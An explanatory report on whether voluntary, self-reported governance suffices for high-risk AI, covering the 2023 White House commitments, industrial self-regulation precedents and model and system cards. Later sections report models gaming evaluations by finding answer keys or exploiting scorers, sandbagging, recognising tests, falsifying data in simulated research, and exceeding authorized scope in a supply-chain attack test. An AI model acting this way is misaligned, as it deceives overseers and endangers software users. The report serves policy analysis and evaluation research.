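# Whether voluntary, self-reported AI governance is enough for high-risk systems

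## What self-reporting is, and what it would have to achieve

In voluntary, self-reported governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the companies that build AI systems promise safety measures, test their own models and publish the results themselves. Few people would ask for more for a chatbot that sometimes gets a date wrong, but whether this is enough is a harder question for high-risk systems. In this report, high-risk systems are AI systems whose misuse or failure could kill or injure many people or disable critical infrastructure. The European Union's AI Act uses the same term for a legal category that covers a different set of systems. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, are the most likely to fit this report's definition.

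Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how it did on internal tests. Much of this never leaves the company, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers. Companies have good reasons to withhold some of it, such as protecting trade secrets and security. But outsiders cannot get the missing information by building a copy, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Testing the public product is only a partial substitute, because the leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they release.

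Outsiders work largely from documents that the developer wrote. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the developer as "both the creator and primary assessor of its technology". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions under which a company ran a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

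A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required a company to make. A self-report is a statement about compliance or risk by the party whose conduct is in question. In AI, self-reports are usually model cards or system cards. A model card is the developer's document on a model's uses, limits and test results, and a system card is a longer document that covers safety tests and safeguards. A safety framework is closer to a promise because it is a company's written policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it will apply.

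### Two questions in one phrase

The term "voluntary self-governance" conflates two separate questions, whether a law or treaty makes a rule binding and whether anyone other than the reporting party checks compliance.

All four combinations exist, at least on paper. The safety pledges that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 were voluntary, and nobody was assigned to check them. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, with no penalties and no supervising agency, but its signatories promised to hire an outside auditor, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives 31 December 2026 as the date for hiring one. The Biological Weapons Convention binds its member states but has no inspectors. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed binding rules on 18 November 2026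 under which the state would set baseline standards and require independent safety testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

A law that requires a company to publish a safety report does not by itself make the report true. The distinction between requiring a report and checking it matters because people tend to assume that "voluntary" means "unchecked" and "legally required" means "checked".

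### Six levels of verification

Verification means that someone else checks whether a declared fact is true or a party is keeping a rule. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists three uses for it: detecting breaches, deterring them, and letting honest parties demonstrate their honesty. An audit is an assessment of a company by an outside body with access to non-public information.

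The scale below ranks arrangements by how much outsiders still have to take on trust. It was made for this report and is not an established standard.

| Level | What happens | What outsiders still take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0. Promise only | The company says what it will do | That it did anything at all |
| 1. Self-report | The company publishes its own account of what it did and found | That the account is true |
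| 2. Self-report compared with outside evidence | Others set the account against incidents, their own tests, suppliers' records or whistleblowers' testimony | Whatever leaves no trace outside the company |
| 3. Audit by a checker the company chose | An outside body sees non-public material on agreed terms | That the company's choice of auditor, and its terms, did not shape the findings |
| 4. Inspection by a checker it did not choose | An inspector examines what the company has declared | That the company declared everything |
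| 5. Short-notice inspection of undeclared sites | Inspectors go, with little warning, where the company reported nothing | That the inspectors knew where to look |

Level 2 can be stronger than it sounds. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power from specialised chips, and most of that leaves a physical and commercial trail. The UN board's brief discusses a scheme in which a developer notifies a government before a large training run, and the firm supplying the computing power confirms the notification before granting access. A developer who filed a false report would then have to deceive the supplier as well. At level 4, an inspector can establish that what a developer declared is correct. Level 5 also lets the inspector look beyond the declaration, which is necessary to establish that nothing was left out.

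The scale does not measure whether a rule is binding. In June 2026 the US president ordered a voluntary regime under which the government would examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A company can stay out of such a scheme, but if it joins, it does not choose its examiner, so the examination itself is at level 4.

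The scale also doesn't measure how deep a check goes. Brundage and colleagues have a separate scale for that, with four "AI Assurance Levels". The first is an audit of one system over a few weeks, which relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second takes months and adds internal documents and interviews with staff across several departments. The third is a multiyear engagement with full access to the models, and the fourth is continuous verification designed to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. A check can rank higher on one scale and lower on the other, since an auditor chosen by the company, with months of access, may well learn more than a government inspector with an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors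 under public oversight, because most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary specialists. Level 4 on the first scale may therefore not always be better than level 3, though a public body could also assign private auditors to companies, which would count as level 4.

### Four conditions

Self-reporting would be enough for high-risk systems only if it met all four of these conditions: it covers every relevant developer, the reports are accurate, breaches come to light in time for someone to act, and breaches have consequences.

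A voluntary scheme is weakest on coverage, almost by definition, because the least careful developer has the most reason to stay out. Checks cost money, so partial participation also puts careful firms at a disadvantage, as Brundage and colleagues note. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, concluded in November 2026 that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, answered that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but small firms with many custom models cannot, and called the plan regulatory capture. His objection has force against a rule that treats all developers alike, but less against one that applies only above some level of capability. Safety advocates reply,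 however, that small models that anyone can download and modify carry their own risks.

A developer can report its results in good faith and still be wrong. Tests before release often do not predict how a model behaves in use, and in experiments some models have performed worse under test than elsewhere, a pattern researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers both problems. In addition, the people judging whether a model is safe enough work for a company that wants to ship it on schedule, which can put pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification.

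A third and more awkward case is a report that misleads even though every sentence in it is true. A developer runs many models, including research versions, customer variants and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An accurate report on the flagship model does not establish what the others can do. The report therefore has to be accurate about the company's risks as a whole, which is a far more demanding standard than accuracy about one model.

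Timely reporting matters more for high-risk AI than in most fields where companies report on themselves. An accounting fraud is still worth uncovering after three years because a court can return some of the money, but nobody can recall a released pathogen. AI systems also change quickly. A company can loosen a filter or connect a new tool without retraining anything, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessment can become misleading within days or weeks. They found that third-party assessments, as of December 2025, were one-off snapshots.

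### The arithmetic of keeping a promise

The last condition, consequences, lends itself to a simple calculation. Let G be what a company gains by breaking a promise, for instance by releasing a model months before it has finished the safety tests. Let p be the probability that someone detects the breach, and L what the company loses if they do. A company that cares only about expected money will keep the promise if

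p × L ≥ G.

If the gain is $100 million and the loss is $500 million, p has to be at least 100/500, or 20%. If the loss is $200 million, p has to be at least 50%. If the loss is $50 million, no amount of checking is enough, because even a company certain of being caught comes out $50 million ahead.

Voluntary self-reporting and competition affect all three of these quantities. Breaking a voluntary promise carries no statutory penalty of its own, so L consists mostly of embarrassment, lost customers and any penalties under general laws against deceptive statements. Self-reporting keeps p low because the main source of evidence is the company with something to hide. Competition raises G because a firm that holds back a model for further tests risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. Companies don't act on this calculation alone, and many of their employees care a good deal about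 safety. But when breaking a promise is profitable, keeping it depends heavily on that concern.

A regulator can deter ordinary misconduct by raising the fine. This doesn't work for mass harm, because the damage can exceed everything the company owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard analysis. An injurer with $30,000 in assets treats a potential liability of $100,000 exactly as it would treat one of $30,000, since it cannot pay more than it owns. Similarly, an electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and spend too little on making it safe.

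In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses a level of care x, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident causing a loss ℓ. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)ℓ, the cost of care plus the expected harm. An injurer with assets y smaller than ℓ, strictly liable for any harm and indifferent to risk, minimises x + p(x)y instead. It therefore takes too little care, and if y is small enough it takes none. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could cause $1 trillion of harm, and a $200 million precaution would cut the chance of that harm by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would save society $1 billion in expected harm, five times its cost, but the company would decline it because its own expected loss would fall by only $50 million.

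Shavell found the problem milder under a negligence rule, where an injurer that took proper care owes nothing. This gives a firm more reason to be careful, but a court must be able to establish what care the firm took. His remedies often have the same requirement. Compulsory liability insurance improves safety when insurers can observe how careful the client is, and can worsen it when they cannot. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such financial requirements may shut out firms with few assets. Some insurers already exclude AI risks altogether. Direct safety regulation does not depend on a firm's assets, but it requires a regulator that can write sensible rules. So the threat of liability is not enough to prevent the worst harms, and prevention depends more on identifying the risks beforehand.

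### The case for voluntary self-reporting

There are serious arguments on the other side, and the most obvious is speed. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, and a company can revise its own policy quickly. Major legislation takes years, and a rule can be out of date before it has done any good. For example, some existing rules use the amount of compute spent on training to decide which models need extra safety measures. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable by using more compute when the model answers, which these thresholds don't count.

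Developers also know their systems best, and a regulator that prescribed each technical safeguard could easily choose the wrong one. The science is also immature, with no settled way to measure whether a model is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may produce useless or harmful policy and waiting may leave people exposed. Until the science matures, several companies trying different methods may learn more than they would under a statute that required a single method, and later laws can draw on their practices. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a self-regulatory standard.

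Voluntary cooperation has also produced results. Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Because outside testers found the problems, this supports leaving companies free to cooperate, but not letting them check themselves. Speed and flexibility are likewise reasons against writing detailed rules into law, but have little bearing on who should confirm that a company did what it said. Only the argument from expertise is relevant to both the rules and the checking, since checkers need expertise to be useful.

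The remaining argument is that damage to reputation can penalize companies without any law. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece, describes AI companies as "hostages of one another" because one firm's disaster would discredit them all. The precedent is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Public support for nuclear energy in the United States fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, and that December the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety across its plants.

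A shared reputation restrains a single firm less than this suggests. If five companies split the $500 million loss from the earlier example evenly, the one that broke its promise loses $100 million, the same amount it gained, so only certain detection would deter it. The other four gained nothing and would lose $400 million between them. That gives them a strong reason to monitor the fifth, if they have some way to find out what it is doing internally.

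## The 2023 White House commitments

The first major safety promises that leading AI companies made to a government included no way for the companies to monitor one another. On 21 July 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

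*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), which contains the full text of the commitments, describes them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### What the companies promised

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on how far their own publications showed that they had kept these promises. The table gives the average score for each promise.

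| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangers, including help with weapons and hacking | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards | 53% |
| 3. Security of model weights | Protect unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal staff | 17% |
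| 4. Outside reporting of flaws | Reward outsiders who find and report problems | 34% |
| 5. Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or other means of identifying AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish the capabilities, limits, proper uses and safety tests of major new models | 64% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Prioritise research on bias, privacy and similar harms | 55% |
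| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safety measures, so the third commitment is one of the most important for high-risk systems.

Some of the promises were fairly specific. Companies promised that their red-teamers would give significant attention to whether a model could make biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop, and whether it could copy itself. Others were so vague that it is hard to imagine a company breaking them. Under the seventh, for example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to "protecting children".

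The commitments also covered fewer models than the table suggests. Where they mentioned particular models, the July text applied only to those more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded any new system only as capable as GPT-4. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), replaced the industry frontier with the company's own most advanced model. This made more sense for a company like Adobe, which was not competing to build the most powerful general-purpose model. But in both versions, red-teaming and public reporting applied to public releases, so a company could use a more powerful model internally for months without having to publish a report on it.

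The commitments contained no penalties. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted one indirect route to enforcement in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has sometimes treated a broken public promise as one. However, the Commission would have to show that a company had broken its promise, and the commitments' vague wording makes that difficult.

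Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reviewed the first year of the commitments. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that even a bounty with many such exclusions arguably complied with the commitments.

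### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken from the wording of the commitments, and applied each to all 16 companies. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every indicator, agreeing on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and all four discussed the rest. That percentage overstates how consistent the scoring was, because the two would have agreed about half the time by chance, given that companies earned about half of the available points.

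One indicator was whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it for their jobs. To get the point, a company had to have published evidence of controls on the weights themselves, not just on code or data. OpenAI got the point for describing an internal service that manages access to sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic did not get it because, although it had discussed access-management tools in its safety policy, it had not stated that they restricted access to weights.

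The average company scored 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13% (four points out of 30), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. On the security of model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. A more detailed table in the same paper shows ten zeros and an average of 23%, because it gives Palantir full marks by default for not building frontier models. Other figures in the paper are also inconsistent (Microsoft has 83% in the text and 73% in the table), so small gaps between companies are weak evidence of real differences.

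Scores differed much more between signing rounds. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 42.5%. Both groups had had at least 15 months to meet the commitments, so the first group's extra time probably doesn't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Inflection, which signed in July, scored 37%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places, although they earned points for sharing information just by being members.

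The highest average, 92% for marking AI content, is partly an artefact of the scoring, because Anthropic got all four points for having made no audio or image models. Those points add 13 percentage points to its overall score, as much as Apple scored in total.

### What a disclosure score can show

Nvidia sells insider-threat detection to its clients but scored zero for having its own programme because it did not clearly disclose one. Salesforce scored zero for red-teaming despite carrying out 19 internal exercises, because it had not shown that they covered the required risks. Either company may have done everything it promised. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, companies have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights. The 17% score for weight security therefore reflects what outsiders could find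 out, and the weights may have been secure.

The scores can also be too high. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI, the top scorer, rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the Post. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, though they note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

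Outsiders disagreed about what OpenAI's bug bounty covered, even though the programme is public. In July 2024 Stein-Perlman said that it excluded problems with the models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks because, in their reading, it had expanded the bounty to include such problems. They cite an OpenAI document from 2023 for this.

On the six-level verification scale, the sixth commitment called for a self-report (level 1) and the rest were bare promises (level 0). Wang and colleagues left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly to be fair to the companies. They could therefore establish which self-reports existed, but they did not test those reports against outside evidence, as level 2 requires.

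The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because Wang and colleagues did not score companies that never signed and had no comparable scores from before July 2023. OpenAI, for example, might have published the same documents without making the commitments.

### What became of the pledges

These scores cover 2023 and 2024. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but this did not cancel the companies' commitments, which were separate from the order. The official text of the commitments is now in an archive of the Biden White House's website, which is no longer updated.

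In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed the Biden-era commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them and would add a section showing where its work matched them. In a paper published that October, Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each, but nobody outside the company was responsible for judging whether it had done enough.

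Attention had moved to newer promises. In May 2024, 16 companies signed commitments in Seoul, including xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, which had not signed the White House commitments. In September 2026, the US government again turned to voluntary promises with the White House Accord.

### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

Two older programmes are better evidence on whether voluntary codes change conduct, because they have run for decades. The first is Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade association, launched in the late 1980s. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, chemical companies feared for their reputation and expected stricter laws. Responsible Care required members to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals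 safely. But members assessed their own progress, and the programme had no explicit penalties for those that fell behind.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, could compare members of a voluntary programme with non-members because a 1986 federal law requires all industrial plants above a certain size to report their toxic chemical releases every year. They took the reports from 1987 to 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared plants with others of similar size in the same industry.

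King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. Once it was running, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members did. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. In the earlier calculation, the penalty for breaking the code was close to zero, so even certain detection would not have deterred a member.

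Because companies chose whether to join, members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. The emissions figures were also self-reported, and many were estimates. But the law required members and non-members to report the same things, which made the comparison possible. AI had no equivalent reporting requirement in 2023, and each company decided what to publish and in what form.

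Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that members' plants had fewer accidents than comparable plants outside the programme. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the owner's plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, AI companies should need little encouragement to guard their weights, which are among their most valuable assets. They would need more encouragement to run a test that could delay a product, because any harm from skipping it would fall mostly on other people.

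### The nuclear industry's peer reviews

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident, is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. The standard account is *Hostages of Each Other* by Joseph Rees (1994). The utilities already had a shared reputation to protect, and INPO let them see what went on inside one another's plants.

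Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff from other utilities. The team spends about two weeks watching operators work, examining equipment and interviewing staff, and INPO then gives the plant an overall grade. It does not publish the grades but shares them with the heads of the other utilities. A chief executive with a badly run plant therefore has to face peers who understand the problem and would suffer from an accident there.

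Bad grades also cost money. Utilities buy property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer they own, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry such insurance, so a utility cannot easily leave INPO. This fits Shavell's finding that compulsory insurance improves safety when the insurer can observe how careful its client is, which this insurer does through INPO's reviews.

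The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stands behind both. It is a federal agency that licenses reactors, keeps its own inspectors at the plants and can order a plant to shut down. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure changed the owner's leadership only after the Commission had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not fixed the problems. In March 1987 the Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the company's board that management's recovery plans were inadequate, and the company's top executives left in 1988.

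INPO is therefore a poor precedent for leaving an industry without outside oversight. Its reviews come closest to level 4 on the six-level scale, because a utility does not choose its inspectors, although the industry as a whole pays for them. The AI companies that signed in 2023 had no peer reviewers, no insurer that based premiums on safety grades, and no regulator that could stop them from running a model.

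Even the full arrangement has failed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the coolant. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the Commission's inspectors had noticed. It is also hard to say how much INPO contributed to making plants safer. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, but the Commission was also tightening its own rules then.

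Commercial competition would also make INPO harder to copy in AI. In the 1980s most US utilities were regional monopolies, so a utility in Illinois lost nothing by showing one in Georgia how to run a reactor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and a rival's engineer who spent two weeks watching their staff would learn commercially useful information as well as safety lessons.

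## Model cards and system cards

Most AI developers meet the sixth White House commitment, on public reporting, by publishing a model card or a system card. The format is older than the commitment. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) with the more modest aim of helping people choosing between models compare them on fairness as well as accuracy. They intended a card to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) lists the nine sections they suggested, which include the model's version and licence, its training and test data, and the risks its developers foresee.

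Mitchell and colleagues wrote two example cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that flags toxic comments. Both cards broke the results down by group. When the smile detector classified someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often if that person was an older man. An average over all the faces would have hidden this difference. Both programs were publicly available, so sceptical readers could run their own tests.

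*What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, found that developers were most likely to fill in the section on training and least likely to fill in those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. Cards only moderately affected how often people downloaded a model, so developers had limited commercial incentive to write good ones.

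Developers introduced system cards as models became general-purpose. Nobody can list all the intended uses of a chatbot that writes software, answers medical questions and plans holidays, so developers began testing for what people might do with a model and what it might do unprompted. They also began to describe the filters, monitoring and tools around the model. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. By May 2026 Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 ran to 244 pages, according to *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026). Outsiders can't repeat much of this testing, because some tests need unreleased versions of the model and others use questions about weapons that developers have good reason to keep private.

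### What Anthropic reports about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day it released the model. The card's most serious tests follow the thresholds in Anthropic's own safety policy.

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which covers novel ones. Its argument is mostly a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had introduced three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2.

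The policy also covers AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its own pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and says external testing produced consistent findings. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators. Anthropic cites no outside test in its summary of the chemical and biological findings. Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 in every hacking test that Anthropic reports, but the company saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities.

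Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, as "low". In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still rated the alignment risk of the company's most capable general-access model as "very low". The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to recent incidents. The "low" rating comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August before Opus 5.5 came out, so it applies to the company's models in general. Anthropic decided that the rating still held after testing Opus 5.5. The explanation for the rating is in the risk report. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months and says they go beyond the analysis in its system cards.

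Anthropic includes unflattering results in the card. Without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious agentic requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations.

"Not reached" is harder to interpret than these results, because the company defines the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had narrowed CB-2 that spring. A model would previously have crossed the threshold by significantly helping people trying to make novel weapons, but under the new description it has to substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic described the change in the card as a clarification, but Mowshowitz considers the new test strictly harder to meet. The August risk report also has a section on an updated threshold for novel weapons, so "not reached"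 may mean different things in two cards.

### How much developers leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored developers since 2023 on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as the wages they pay for data labour. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their flagship models, and the index's researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

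The average score was 40 out of 100. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest, with 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used the models after release.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, but these scores are not directly comparable because each edition measured something slightly different. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the researchers searched for public information themselves in 2023, whereas in 2024 developers submitted reports and disclosed new information in the process. For 2025, the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Without those two, the 2025 average would have been about 45, so they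 account for roughly 5 of the 18 points lost. The stricter indicators probably account for some of the rest.

The index is also a weak guide to high-risk systems. It covers labour, data and many other subjects besides dangerous capabilities, and IBM earned the top score with Granite 3.3, which was not among the world's most capable models. A company could disclose nearly everything on the index's list and still have run poor tests of whether its model can help someone develop biological weapons.

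Developers sometimes publish a card after releasing the model, or never publish one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that the company had already tested the model's safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Within days Google had opened the model to free users of its Gemini app, and it published a short card in mid-April. That month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and told TechCrunch that there would be no separate system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a card, though it promoted the model as the most intelligent in the world. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish a card until August.

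OpenAI's explanation is the most defensible of these, since a full report on every minor update would take a lot of work and give readers little information. Google's is weaker, because calling a release experimental does not reduce the risk once anyone can use the model. But each company decided for itself what counted as "experimental" or "frontier", and therefore whether it had to publish a card.

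A card can be published on time and still contain little detail. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. This is one commentator's opinion, and length is a crude measure, but there is no agreed minimum to compare a card with.

### Why an accurate card can mislead

Developers make simple mistakes in their reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. Anthropic later published a correction because it had also trained the model on questions from the public test set. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised its scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. Both companies deserve credit for disclosing their errors, but outsiders would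 have struggled to find either one.

Mistakes of this kind are fixable. It is harder to know what to make of a card when every number in it is right.

A test shows only what a model did with the time and computing power it had. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reports that raising the usual caps on computing power changes both the measured capability of AI agents and how fast frontier models appear to be improving. A developer that finds no dangerous capability may therefore have stopped the test too early to detect one.

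Cheating also makes test results harder to interpret. A model asked to solve a hard task may find the answer key or exploit a flaw in the scoring program, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure to over 270 hours when it counted as success. Either choice is defensible, because a model that cheated has not shown that it can do the task but may well be able to. A card that printed only one of these figures would be accurate, but it would not show that the other scoring method changes the estimate by a factor of about 24.

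Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in about half of Apollo's samples that it might be under evaluation. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, and OpenAI included that conclusion in its card.

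OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra voiced suspicion more often than Sol, but only in a small minority of tasks. The gap in flags remained when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced suspicion. This is better evidence than a test with an obvious trap, although it only accounts for suspicions that a model writes down.

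Even a perfect score leaves room for rare failures. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability r in each independent run. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So a tester who sees none in n runs can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Apollo ran a version of its task that explained the harm bad data would cause 20,000 times, and Astra never falsified anything. By this rule, the true rate could still be 0.015%, or 150 cases in a million. That rate would be excellent for typing errors, but it is less reassuring when one failure could cause a disaster. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in testing.

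Developers often use AI models as judges because nobody can read tens of thousands of transcripts. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the card is sometimes more reassuring than the evidence supports, partly because the judges were models very similar to Opus 4.8 and might share its blind spots. The essay does not claim that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

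### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the launch in seven points, including that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope". AISI tested both models on one way of exceeding that scope and found that Astra did worse.

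AISI tested Astra for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people install, because AI models had recently attacked real open-source projects. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes how AISI put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk. AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, mostly at maximum reasoning effort and with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Those safeguards would probably have blocked much of what followed.

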